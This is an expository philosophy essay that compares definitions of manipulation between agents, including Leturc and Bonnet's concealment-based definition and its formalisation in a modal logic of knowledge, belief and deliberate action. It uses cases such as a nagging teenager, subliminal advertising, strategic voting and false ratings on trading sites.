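# Defining manipulation between agents, and how it differs from coercion, persuasion and deception

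## What a definition of manipulation has to sort

The philosopher Noggle (2021) opens *Manipulation in Politics* by describing manipulation, roughly, as a way of getting someone to do something they were not at first inclined to do. This is a fair starting point but far too broad for a definition, because it also covers good arguments, threats, lies and polite requests. Philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists disagree about what sets manipulation apart. Some think it has to be hidden from the person being manipulated. Others think it works by trickery or by impairing the person's reasoning, and still others think plain pressure can be enough.

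### Agents, influence and the neighbours of manipulation

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is anything that takes in information and acts on it towards some end: a person, a company, a program that buys and sells. A multi-agent system is a setting in which several agents, human or artificial, act and affect one another. Reputation systems are a simple example. The members of a trading site rate one another, and a dishonest member can post false ratings to steer the rest towards partners of its own choosing. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, start from cases like this one and define manipulation as one agent's deliberate use of another while making sure that the other does not know it. ("BIAT" stands for a family of logics about what agents bring about.)

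Influence is any way in which one agent changes what another, the target, believes, wants or does. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models sway one another, reserves the word for deliberate, strategic steering and leaves out accidental influence. The wider sense is a safer starting point because people disagree about whether manipulation must be deliberate. The paper also limits influence to what works through the target's own decisions, which excludes physical force, and that limit is worth keeping. A robber who points a gun influences the victim's decision to hand over the wallet, whereas one who snatches it from the victim's pocket doesn't influence any decision.

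Rational persuasion means offering reasons or evidence that the target can weigh for itself. The word "rational" is needed because "persuasion" alone often covers more. Smith and colleagues, for example, count framing and social pressure as persuasion, along with argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as the kind of persuasion that circumvents or degrades the target's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) separates the two because persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often works covertly. Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to use the word "persuasion", since both papers contrast manipulation with an appeal to reasons.

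In ordinary use, coercion is getting someone to act by threat or force. Deception is intentionally causing a false belief. It can be done with true statements, which is called paltering. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of a seller whose car has broken down often in the past year. When a buyer asks about mechanical problems, the seller truthfully replies that the car drives very smoothly and handles well.

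Much everyday influence doesn't fit neatly into any of these three descriptions. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya into some course of action and is unwilling to force her. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, undermine her trust in her own judgment, or let her see that he will sulk if she refuses. People sometimes call each of these manipulation. But influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion isn't necessarily manipulation, so a definition has to say which kinds count.

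### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Noggle's entry separates two questions. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative and what makes them so. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. The two are easy to confuse because saying that someone manipulated another person is normally a criticism.

What manipulation is and whether it is wrong are different questions. A robber does far more wrong than a sulking teenager, but the teenager is more likely to be manipulating someone. Still, a definition of manipulation limits what anyone can plausibly say about its wrongness. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences. Then, coercion aside, it is always wrong to influence anyone except by rational persuasion. Few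 people would accept that, so we have to give up either the definition or the moral claim.

Defining manipulation as wrongful influence, just as "murder" means wrongful killing, faces two objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this definition with the case of an interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where she has hidden a bomb. The interrogator seems to manipulate her, and seems justified in doing so. If manipulation were wrong by definition, one of those judgments would have to be false. The philosopher Allen Wood objects more generally that if a moral argument is to rest on facts about what somebody did, the words describing those facts should not already imply a moral judgment.

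Most philosophers therefore hold a weaker view than an absolute ban. On one view, manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but other considerations can outweigh the wrong. The interrogator would then still have a reason to prefer a non-manipulative method if there were one. On another view, manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and in some cases it isn't wrong at all, as seems true when a footballer feints or a play works on its audience's feelings.

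How plausible such a presumption is depends on how many acts the definition covers. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book that the entry discusses, counts as manipulation the small non-rational ways people smooth over awkwardness and calm one another's insecurities, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. A critic whose definition excludes those acts could agree with Cohen about the morality of each one and still say that manipulation is usually wrong, because the two would disagree only about the definition. Engineers may not need to answer the evaluation question. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposes a description of manipulative communication by AI systems without taking a position on whether manipulation is always wrong.

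### The manipulation of the free-will debate

Philosophers writing on free will also use the word for something much more drastic, typically when somebody else has reprogrammed all or most of a person's mind through supernatural intervention, direct engineering of the brain or radical indoctrination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation. Its main use is in an argument for incompatibilism, the view that free will cannot exist in a deterministic world, where earlier causes settle every event. The first premise is the intuition that a person reprogrammed in this way does not act freely. The second is that living in a deterministic world is relevantly like having been reprogrammed. The conclusion is that nobody in a deterministic world acts freely.

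Irving, by contrast, leaves most of Tonya's mind as he found it and relies on her to make the choice herself. His tactics might still take away a little of what global manipulation takes away completely, but few philosophers have explored this possibility. The distinction matters in practice when the agents are programs, because rewriting another agent's code comes close to what the thought experiments imagine. A definition of ordinary manipulation need not cover that case.

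### Attempt and success

In one common use, "manipulate" implies that the attempt succeeded. If a customer sees through a sales trick and walks out, the seller tried to manipulate her and failed. "Deceive" also implies success, but "lie" does not, because a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024), a legal analysis, distinguishes manipulating someone from attempting to. A manipulative practice is an attempt, and how manipulative it is depends on how likely it is to succeed. To find that an agent manipulated a target, one has to show both that the practice was manipulative and that it affected the outcome. Someone who uses a trick to sell a car to a customer who had already decided to buy it has therefore not manipulated the customer, because the trick did not produce the sale. The analysis also requires that the agent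 intends some aspect of the influence to stay hidden, or does not care whether it does, but this condition is contested.

Some definitions in the literature describe attempted manipulation, and others describe only successful manipulation. Noggle's 1996 account and Joel Rudinow's 1978 account define the attempt. Leturc and Bonnet define the successful act, in which the target actually acts, or refrains from acting, as the manipulator wanted. So when a ploy fails, Noggle can call it a manipulative action and Leturc and Bonnet can deny that any manipulation took place, without disagreeing about what manipulation is. To set that difference aside, each case below is a success, in which the target acts as it does because of the influence.

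### Seven cases

| Case | What happens | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robber | A robber points a gun at a passer-by, who hands over a wallet. | Coercion, not manipulation |
| The doctor | A doctor lays out the evidence for a drug and answers questions. The patient finds it convincing and takes the drug. | Rational persuasion, not manipulation |
| The car dealer | A dealer states a mileage well below the true figure. The buyer believes it and buys the car. | Deception; whether also manipulation is in dispute |
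| The teenager | A teenager wants a new phone and nags a parent until the parent gives in. In a second version the teenager uses a guilt trip. | Manipulation, though not on every account |
| The trust-building seller | An online seller works to win a customer's trust in order to make a sale. The customer comes to trust the seller and buys. | In dispute |
| The subliminal advertisement | A film contains an image of a drink, too brief for anyone to notice. Viewers buy the drink because of it. | Manipulation |
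| The friend | A friend openly asks for help with moving house and gets it. | Not manipulation |

The verdicts in the table are mostly those that philosophers expect from ordinary speakers, and researchers have done little to check them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) calls for more study of the folk concept of manipulation, including whether political or personal factors change where people draw the line. In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, American respondents each read one short story about a decision on voting or healthy eating, and judged rational influences less undue than ones that did not work through reason. That fits the usual verdict on the doctor, but the study concerned undue influence and autonomy, which people may not equate with manipulation. In *On manipulation by emotional AI*, a qualitative study of adults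 in the United Kingdom, participants worried about technology that covertly exploits people's weaknesses and, in one of the two settings, about damage to their capacity for rational thought. Some also spoke of psychological pressure. Ordinary concern about manipulation thus seems to have several strands, but a study of this kind cannot establish which of them belong in a definition.

The verdicts on the robber, the friend and the doctor are the firmest of the seven. Leturc and Bonnet use the robber as an example of influence without manipulation because, they say, he makes sure the victim knows about the pressure. The friend is worth including, even though the case looks easy, because a careless definition can misclassify a request. The friend has offered no evidence that helping would be good for the helper. If manipulation were all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion,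 the friend would be a manipulator unless a bare request counts as offering a reason.

The doctor clearly avoids manipulation only if she does nothing except inform the patient, who then takes the drug because the evidence supports it. There is some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures are equivalent. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who picks the wording for that effect is manipulating the patient.

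The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate wildly what subliminal images can do, so a real subliminal advertisement may be no more than an attempt at manipulation. Most writers regard an imagined, effective one as a clear case. It also matters what the advertisement hides. Viewers may know that the company wants to sell them a drink, as they would with an ordinary commercial, but they don't notice the image and so don't know how the company is influencing them.

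The car dealer clearly deceives the buyer, but philosophers disagree about whether a plain lie is already manipulation. Some treat deception as the kind of manipulation in which the faulty mental state the target adopts is a belief. Others keep the two apart, and ordinary speech does not clearly favour either side, so leaving the dealer out does not by itself refute a definition. It would be stranger for a definition to separate the dealer from the paltering seller merely because the seller's words were true.

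The teenager who nags and guilt-trips a parent for a phone raises a different problem. Nagging and guilt trips are among the most common things people call manipulation, yet nothing about the nagging is secret, because the parent knows who wants the phone and what the nagging is for. Anyone who thinks manipulation must be hidden has to explain why this case isn't manipulation, or find something hidden in it. Whether the guilt trip seems manipulative also depends on its background. If the parent had promised the phone and broken the promise, some guilt would be appropriate, and calling the teenager manipulative would be less natural. The example therefore assumes that the parent owes the teenager nothing and that the guilt is out of proportion to anything the parent has done.

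The remaining case is the trust-building seller, Leturc and Bonnet's worked example. The seller tells the customer that she can trust him on quality, that she will not find a better product elsewhere, and that she is free to check for herself. They count this as manipulation if he also makes sure she does not know that he is building her trust to get her to buy. They do not say whether the product is good. If it is, and the seller believes what he says, the customer may end up with a true belief and a sensible purchase, and many people would see only ordinary salesmanship. If he would have said the same about a bad product, calling him manipulative seems much more natural, even though he has said and done the same things.

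## Manipulation as concealed use of another agent

Leturc and Bonnet define manipulation as deliberately instrumentalising another agent while making sure to conceal this from it. To instrumentalise an agent is to use it as a means to an end. They count only influence on what the other agent does as instrumentalisation, so changing a customer's opinion of a product doesn't qualify, but getting her to buy it does.

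An effect is deliberate if the agent has fully decided on it and anticipated it. A café owner's slow music may keep her customers at their tables for longer without their realising it. She has instrumentalised them if she chose the music so that they would stay and order more, but not if she plays it because she likes it.

"Making sure to conceal" requires more than ignorance on the target's side. The café's customers probably don't think about the music, even if the owner would happily explain it to anyone who asked. On a natural reading of the definition, she manipulates them only if she also makes sure they don't find out what she is doing. Without this condition, the friend who openly asks for help with moving house would also count as a manipulator, because the friend deliberately gets someone to do something as a means to an end.

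### Where the definition came from

Writers on politics, marketing and psychiatry sometimes define manipulation as altering people's judgment and so depriving them of part of their judgment and deliberate choice. Leturc and Bonnet rejected this definition as too broad because it would include rational persuasion, deception and even coercion. Their objection is stronger against the first half of the definition than against the whole. A doctor who explains the evidence for a drug alters the patient's judgment but does not seem to deprive the patient of any of it. Coercion and deception are harder for the full definition to exclude, because a robber leaves his victim very little choice and a liar distorts the information on which his victim's choice is based.

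They wanted a definition that preserved the ordinary distinctions between manipulation and related concepts. They attribute the complaint about overly broad definitions to "most psychologists", but the sentence they quote in support is by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who observed in 1978 that most people would distinguish manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. They also quote Sapir Handelman, whose 2009 book on thought manipulation opens by describing it as close to coercion, persuasion and deception but not identical to any of them. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, starts from the same two remarks and treats them as a merely negative characterisation, since they cover only what manipulation is not.

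For the positive part of their definition, Leturc and Bonnet turned to concealment. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), defined manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning the decision they would otherwise have made. He also wrote that manipulation happens invisibly. When we tell people they are being manipulated, he argued, we think we are telling them something new.

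Leturc and Bonnet conclude that manipulation is necessarily hidden from its target, but Goodin's sentence doesn't support a claim that strong. As Noggle quotes it, the sentence begins with "In the strongest sense", which the 2020 paper leaves out. If manipulation is invisible only in the strongest sense of the word, there may be weaker senses in which the target can see it. Goodin's remark about warnings doesn't settle the matter either. "You are in danger" is usually news to the person who hears it, but that doesn't mean danger is necessarily hidden.

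Handelman claimed that during manipulation "the target cannot identify that he operates under a manipulative influence". This can't serve as a definition by itself, because it uses the word "manipulative". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his approach suggests placing an influence on one scale from rational persuasion to coercion and on another from rational persuasion to outright lying, and he adds a third dimension for how much control the influence exerts. An influence could then be somewhat manipulative. Leturc and Bonnet kept the condition of the target's ignorance but dropped the scales, so under their definition an act either is manipulation or isn't.

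They describe their definition as a synthesis, adapted to multi-agent systems, of Handelman's book and work by Akopova on linguistic manipulation, Cohen on manipulation and deception, and Todd in an encyclopedia of ethics. The definition omits Goodin's second condition, since it doesn't require that the target would have decided differently or that the manipulator thinks so.

Their later article, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), changes the wording slightly, describing manipulation as a deliberate effect of one agent to instrumentalise another while making sure to conceal "that effect". In the 2020 wording, the manipulator conceals the instrumentalisation. Suppose a colleague sighs loudly over his workload so that you will offer to help, and you do. You know that the sigh moved you, but you think it was involuntary. If instrumentalisation just means getting you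 to act, you know that he did that, but not that he did it on purpose. The 2022 wording clearly counts this as manipulation, as long as he also made sure that you wouldn't realise. The 2020 wording does so only if "instrumentalisation" means something deliberate, as it seems to. The change therefore looks like a clarification.

Later formal work has kept concealment. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) gives belief change, concealment and intent as the conditions for manipulation. Belief change isn't among Leturc and Bonnet's conditions. It is a natural requirement for manipulation in conversation, but it could wrongly exclude a subliminal advertisement that gets people to buy a drink without changing any belief they have about it.

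### What a manipulator can hide

People who agree that manipulation is hidden often disagree about what the manipulator hides. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* argues that calling manipulation hidden is of little use until someone specifies what is hidden. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* notes that some manipulators hide the stimulus, while others show it openly and hide their own role or intentions. There are at least four things a manipulator might hide.

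A manipulator can hide that there is any influence. Diners who pick up a salad from the shelf at eye level may not realise that the cafeteria manager put it there to make them choose it. A manipulator can also hide how the influence works. Cohen gives the example of toothpaste containing an inert white pigment, which makers add only to suggest cleanliness. Buyers know that the company wants to sell them toothpaste, but they don't know what the pigment is for. A manipulator can also hide the aim, as a news programme does when it chooses and frames its stories to suit an unannounced agenda. Or a manipulator can hide who is exerting the influence. Someone who reads a glowing review knows that it is meant to recommend the product, but may not know that the seller wrote it.

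Hiding the influence normally hides the other three as well. The reverse doesn't hold, because the toothpaste buyer knows who wants her money and why. So it matters a lot which kind of ignorance an account requires.

Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, complained that political science and philosophy had done little to clarify the idea, although allegations of manipulation were common in political life. Noggle sets out Ware's four conditions for manipulation. The manipulator changes the target's tastes, values, choices or reasons for choosing. The manipulator also restricts or "structures" the alternatives so that the target is more likely to choose as the manipulator wishes, for example by withholding information. The target doesn't know about, or doesn't understand, how the manipulator affects those choices. And we would normally hold a moral agent in the manipulator's position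 responsible for the results. Under the third condition, a target who knows that someone is influencing her can still be manipulated if she doesn't understand how.

Alan Strudler (2005) also looks at how the influence works, but he adds a causal requirement that the chain of events changing the target's behaviour must succeed only because the target is unaware of it. He offers this as sufficient for manipulation and says that it isn't a complete account. If diners would take the salad just as often after the manager had explained the arrangement, the influence doesn't depend on their ignorance, so Strudler's condition isn't met.

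Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence: influencing people in a way they aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The second condition excludes influences that a moment's attention would reveal. It also means that whether an influence counts as manipulation depends partly on how easily the target could have noticed it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* raises the worry that the hidden-influence view may shift some of the burden of combating manipulation from the perpetrator to the victim.

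Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield defines manipulation as an intentional attempt to get another agent to will or do something other than what the manipulator takes that agent's will to be, using methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. Deniability is a weaker condition than concealment, because a target may be quite sure what the manipulator intends and still be unable to prove it.

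| Account | What the target doesn't know | Where the ignorance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ware | How the influence works | Left open |
| Strudler | The chain of events behind its own behaviour | Left open, but the influence works only because of the ignorance |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | That there is influence, or how it works | Left open, but the target couldn't easily find out |
| Belohrad | The aim | The manipulator projects a false one |
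| Whitfield | The aim, or at least nobody can pin it on the manipulator | The manipulator's methods obscure it |
| Leturc and Bonnet | That this agent is deliberately getting it to act | The manipulator makes sure of it |

Leturc and Bonnet's entry combines several of the four. They count a target as manipulated only if it doesn't know that a particular agent is deliberately getting it to do a particular thing. It may not know this because it has missed the influence, mistaken the aim or misidentified the source. Their definition doesn't require the target to be unaware of how the influence works, which causes some trouble with their example of advertising. They say that an ordinary advertiser is only influencing people, because the effort to sell is in the open, and that one who uses subliminal images is manipulating them, because he conceals his "real strategy". But viewers of a subliminal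 advertisement for a drink also know that the company wants to sell it to them.

The best reply is that knowing someone wants you to buy is different from knowing that they are making you buy. Most viewers of the subliminal image would know only that the company wants them to buy. But a viewer who has read about the campaign might correctly conclude, as she reaches for the drink, that something in the film has made her want it. She would know that the company has deliberately got her to buy, but not how. Ware could still call this manipulation. On Leturc and Bonnet's wording it isn't, unless they count the method as part of the instrumentalisation.

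But adding the method could make the definition too broad. Patients rarely understand the psychology by which their doctor's explanation convinces them, and nobody thinks this makes the explanation manipulative. The same problem arises with software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) observes that many AI systems may already count as covert because we understand so little about how they work, and that even the designers of recommender systems don't fully understand them. If ignorance of the mechanism were enough, almost any recommendation would be hidden influence. The requirement that the manipulator ensure the other agent's ignorance avoids this result, because a system can be opaque without its maker hiding anything. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues with language models, avoids it by looking instead for an undisclosed objective that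 the user hasn't consented to and has no reason to suspect.

### Resistance, consent and Kant

The target's ignorance matters most directly because it keeps her from resisting. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a review of Goodin's book, argues that the worst political manipulation often meets no resistance because nobody can resist what they don't know about. A target has to notice a covert influence before she can take it into account in her decision, argue with it or walk away from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with autonomy, or self-government. Many philosophers think autonomy requires a person to reflect critically on what moves her, and she can't reflect on an influence she hasn't noticed.

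Saying that people "cannot resist" covert influence is a little too strong, because they can protect themselves against influences they haven't detected by following general rules, such as never buying anything on the first visit. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* claims, more carefully, that the target of covert influence may fail to resist it and cannot consent to it. The point about consent is more fundamental, and it links the definition to Kant.

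Kant held that we must never use people merely as means. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way. The transaction the borrower has planned works only if the lender believes the promise. A lender who saw through the promise might still hand over the money, but he would be making a gift, not agreeing to that transaction.

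In the 1980s, Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill developed this into a test of possible consent. Under this test, using a person merely as a means is acting on a plan that she couldn't consent to, whatever she would have said if asked. Korsgaard argues that a person can consent only if she knows what is going on, which lying prevents, and has some power over it, which coercion takes away.

Leturc and Bonnet don't appeal to Kant, but their definition fits his test of whether someone is used merely as a means very well. Kant allows using people as means, as we all do when we hire a plumber or ask a friend to carry a sofa, but not merely as means. In Leturc and Bonnet's definition, the manipulator instrumentalises another person and conceals it, so that person lacks the knowledge needed to consent. The manipulator couldn't ask for consent without revealing the use, which would then no longer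 be concealed. On this reading, concealment turns ordinary use of another person into the kind Kant condemned, which is the strongest reason for putting it at the centre of a definition.

The argument also helps to show what the manipulator has to hide. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works. Someone who buys a hypnosis recording to help her stop smoking knows who made it and what it is for, and can consent to it even though she won't notice the suggestions taking effect. She does need to know that someone is using the influence on her, and for what purpose. The argument from consent therefore supports accounts on which the manipulator hides the aim or the use much more than it supports accounts on which the target need only be ignorant of the mechanism.

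This argument has two limits. First, people can agree in advance to some kinds of concealed influence, as an audience does when it pays to see a conjuror, so concealing a particular act doesn't always rule out consent to it. Second, the argument is about why concealed use is objectionable, so it can't show that all manipulation is concealed. Someone who thinks that nagging and guilt trips are manipulation could accept everything Kant says about the false promise and conclude that manipulation is sometimes wrong for that reason and sometimes for another.

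### Manipulation that does no harm

Leturc and Bonnet call the target a "victim" and introduce their topic with selfish, dishonest and malicious agents, but their definition doesn't require the target to lose anything. Goodin's is stricter because it requires the influence to go against what the target would have decided. According to City Ethics' account of his book, the manipulator must also abuse the target, not just benefit from the manipulation.

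The philosopher Patricia Greenspan uses Tom Sawyer's fence as an example of manipulation that might be benign. Tom has to whitewash a fence and would rather be with his friends. He pretends to enjoy the job so much that they take it over and pay him for the chance. He is a manipulator on Leturc and Bonnet's definition because he deliberately gets his friends to do his work and hides that he is using them. He also meets Goodin's two official conditions, since he deceives his friends and they hadn't planned to spend the day painting. But if manipulation requires abuse, it is doubtful that he manipulated them.

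A manipulator may want only to help. Suppose a man's doctor has told him to exercise and he won't. His daughter knows that he will do anything for his dog, so she tells him that the dog looks stiff and needs an hour's walk every day. The dog is fine, but the father walks it and his health improves. She deliberately got him to act and made sure that he didn't know why. His health was an end she had adopted, and she used him as a means to it. Using someone in this way doesn't require a selfish end. The definition therefore makes her a manipulator, and I think most people would agree, even if many would also forgive her.

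There is a good reason to leave harm out of the definition. If the father had slipped on the ice and broken his hip, her conduct that morning would have been the same, and it would be odd if the fall made her a manipulator. *The Hidden Puppet Master* also separates the two matters, asking first whether an influence is manipulation and then whether it benefits the user. Goodin's condition about the putative will is also hard to apply in practice. City Ethics objects that nobody can simply assume what the public would have wanted. Whitfield avoids this difficulty by asking what the manipulator believes the target's will to be, whether or not that belief is correct.

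But a definition that doesn't require harm covers many cases. Friends who lure someone to a restaurant for her surprise party meet every condition, because they deliberately get her to go there and make sure she doesn't know what they are doing. Few people would seriously call this manipulation, though Cohen uses the word broadly enough to include such cases. A narrower definition could require that the influence go against the target's interests, which would exclude both the surprise party and the case of the daughter.

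### Misreported rankings and false ratings

In voting theory, "manipulation" has a technical meaning much older than Leturc and Bonnet's definition. A voter manipulates an election when she reports false preferences and so gets a result she prefers to the one honest voting would have produced. Leturc and Bonnet cite Allan Gibbard's 1973 paper as an example of research on this kind of manipulation. Gibbard proved that every voting system that doesn't use chance can be manipulated in this way if at least three outcomes are possible and no single voter can dictate the result.

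For example, suppose Iris, Jon and Kim have to choose a city for a meeting. Each ranks four cities, and a city gets 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last place. Iris's true order is Berlin, Athens, Cairo, Delhi. Jon's is Athens, Berlin, Cairo, Delhi, and Kim's is Cairo, Athens, Berlin, Delhi. If everyone reports their true order, Athens wins with 7 points to Berlin's 6. But suppose Iris reports Berlin, Delhi, Cairo, Athens.

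| City | Jon | Kim | Iris, honest | Total | Iris, misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 3 | 2 | 2 | **7** | 0 | 5 |
| Berlin | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | **6** |
| Cairo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Delhi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Berlin now wins, and Iris has manipulated the vote in Gibbard's sense. But she hasn't instrumentalised Jon or Kim. They filled in the same ballots as before, for the same reasons, and she neither got them to do anything nor kept them from doing anything. They may not know her true ranking, but Berlin would still have won if she had told them her plan after they handed in their ballots. Her vote therefore meets neither half of Leturc and Bonnet's definition.

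The committee as a whole might be the target. *On the concept of political manipulation* (Whitfield, 2022) includes a voter who submits an inaccurate ranking among its opening cases of manipulation, and it distinguishes the manipulation of individuals from that of committees, institutions and states. If a committee is an agent, Iris did get it to choose Berlin. It is less clear that she concealed anything from it. A committee knows things, if at all, through its members or its records, and she could have told every member what she was doing. The rule that adds up the points has no beliefs about why anyone ranked Athens last, so she could not have concealed her reasons from it.

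It would be different if Iris had falsely told Kim that the hotels in Athens were full, and Kim had moved Athens to the bottom of her ballot. Athens would drop to 5 points, and Berlin would win with 7 if Kim put it second. Iris would then have used Kim's vote and hidden this from her. Leturc and Bonnet themselves describe this kind of influence on voting, in which the manipulator pushes other agents towards an option and conceals the effort.

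Noggle would call Iris's false ranking situational manipulation, in which someone gets their way by changing the situation. Psychological manipulation instead changes the target's state of mind. Gerrymandering, or drawing electoral districts to suit one party, also changes the result without changing anybody's vote. Noggle compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap, and suspects that the two may be quite different. A trap closes off options, but people usually disguise it, which may be why we readily call it manipulation. Computer scientists also use the word broadly. Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition Tactics*, use "strategic election manipulation" for both bribery and control, which includes adding or removing voters. A bribed voter normally knows who is paying and for what, so the briber uses him openly.

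Posting false ratings on a trading site comes much closer to meeting Leturc and Bonnet's definition. The ratings can change which seller a buyer chooses, whereas Jon and Kim did not act any differently. Leturc and Bonnet point out that the lie works only if the other members don't realise that the rater meant to mislead them. So the rater has a reason to conceal the scheme as well as to carry it out, and if he does both, he is a manipulator by their definition.

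*Manipulation on multi-agents systems*, a doctoral thesis, uses "manipulations" more broadly, for strategic behaviour in general. In its study of hedonic games, where agents form groups according to whom they want to be with, agents manipulate by reporting false preferences or taking on false identities. For reputation systems, it proposes using a statistical measure of credibility to detect false feedback and filter it out. This is a sensible way to protect buyers, but the filter works on the ratings and doesn't depend on why anyone gave them. An honest member who praises a bad seller by mistake misleads buyers just as a liar would, and the filter might well discard both reports, although only the liar has manipulated anyone.

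## The concealment definition in formal logic

Leturc and Bonnet also write their definition as a formula in a modal logic they call KBE, which has operators for what an agent knows, believes, brings about and brings about deliberately. The formula specifies some details that the verbal definition leaves unclear, such as exactly what the target must not know. It also makes the definition easier to test, because anyone can build a small model of a situation and calculate whether the formula is true in it.

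### Possible worlds and the four operators

A possible world is one complete way things could be within the model. A model of a used-car sale might have only four worlds, since the gearbox is either sound or faulty and the customer either buys the car or doesn't. The statement "the customer buys the car" is true in two of these worlds. The logic treats a statement as the set of worlds in which it is true.

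Below, i is the manipulator, j is the target, and φ (phi) is any statement. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then".

**Kⱼφ** means that j knows that φ. For each world, the model specifies which worlds j can't rule out, and j knows φ if φ is true in all of them. A customer who hasn't had the gearbox checked can't rule out the worlds in which it is faulty, so she doesn't know that it is sound, even if it is.

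**Bⱼφ** means that j believes φ, which holds when φ is true in every world that fits j's beliefs. Beliefs can be false because the actual world need not be one of these. An agent can never rule out the actual world, so nobody can know something false. Leturc and Bonnet also assume that agents believe whatever they know and always know what they do and don't believe.

**Eᵢφ** means that i's actions lead to φ. The model specifies which worlds are compatible with what i does, and φ must be true in all of them. It doesn't matter whether i wanted or expected φ.

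Eᵈᵢφ means that i deliberately brings about φ. For each world, the model lists the results that i deliberately brings about, each represented as a set of worlds. Eᵈᵢφ is true at a world if the set of worlds where φ is true is on that world's list. It isn't enough for φ to follow from something else on the list. Logicians call this neighbourhood semantics, and it allows KBE to separate what someone aims at from what else happens as a result.

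### The staged car crash

Leturc and Bonnet needed the fourth operator because existing logics of action didn't draw this distinction the way they wanted. They consider two families of these logics, STIT ("sees to it that") and BIAT ("brings it about that"), which both describe an action only by its results. Troquard explains in *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"* that BIAT logics leave out the means of action. This suits a definition of manipulation, since people can manipulate by lying, spreading rumours or using emotional blackmail, and a definition shouldn't have to list every method.

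Suppose a man deliberately crashes his car to collect the insurance, and the crash kills a bystander. In a STIT logic, an agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every world compatible with his choice. Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor, whose 2016 logic of social influence uses STIT, count a result as deliberate if the agent sees to it and it wasn't inevitable. Both the crash and the death pass this test, because his choice led to them and neither would have happened if he had stayed at home. Leturc and Bonnet object that only the crash was deliberate.

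A BIAT-style operator can avoid this result. Suppose a model has three worlds: one in which the crash kills the bystander, one in which the crash harms nobody, and one in which there is no crash. The first is the actual world, and the only item on the man's list there is the set containing both crash worlds, so he has deliberately brought about the crash. His actions also led to the death, but he hasn't deliberately brought it about, because "the bystander dies" is true only in the first world, and the set containing just that world isn't on his list. In KBE, Eᵢ is true of both the crash and the death, but Eᵈᵢ is true only of the crash.

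This works only if the person building the model includes a world where the aim occurs without the side effect, in this case one where the crash harms nobody. If the bystander died in every crash world and in no others, "the car crashes" and "the bystander dies" would be the same set of worlds, and Eᵈᵢ couldn't be true of one and false of the other.

### What deliberate effects require

BIAT logics share some basic principles. *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic* (2015) includes three of them among the core principles of logics of agency: whatever someone brings about is true, nobody can bring about a tautology, and someone who brings about A and brings about B also brings about "A and B". A tautology, written ⊤, is a statement that is true in every world, such as "it is raining or it isn't". KBE keeps these principles for Eᵈ and adds two axioms about knowledge.

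| Axiom | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| Eᵈᵢφ ⇒ Eᵢφ | If i deliberately brings about φ, then i's actions lead to φ. |
| Eᵈᵢφ ∧ Eᵈᵢψ ⇒ Eᵈᵢ(φ ∧ ψ) | If i deliberately brings about φ and deliberately brings about ψ, then i deliberately brings about the two together. |
| ¬Eᵈᵢ⊤ | Nobody deliberately brings about something that is true whatever happens. |
| Eᵈᵢφ ⇒ KᵢEᵈᵢφ | If i deliberately brings about φ, then i knows that it does. |
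| ¬Eᵈᵢφ ⇒ Kᵢ¬Eᵈᵢφ | If i does not deliberately bring about φ, then i knows that it doesn't. |

The first axiom means that an agent deliberately brings about only what actually happens, because KBE also assumes that whatever an agent's actions lead to is true. For example, an advertiser whose campaign sells nothing has not deliberately got anyone to buy.

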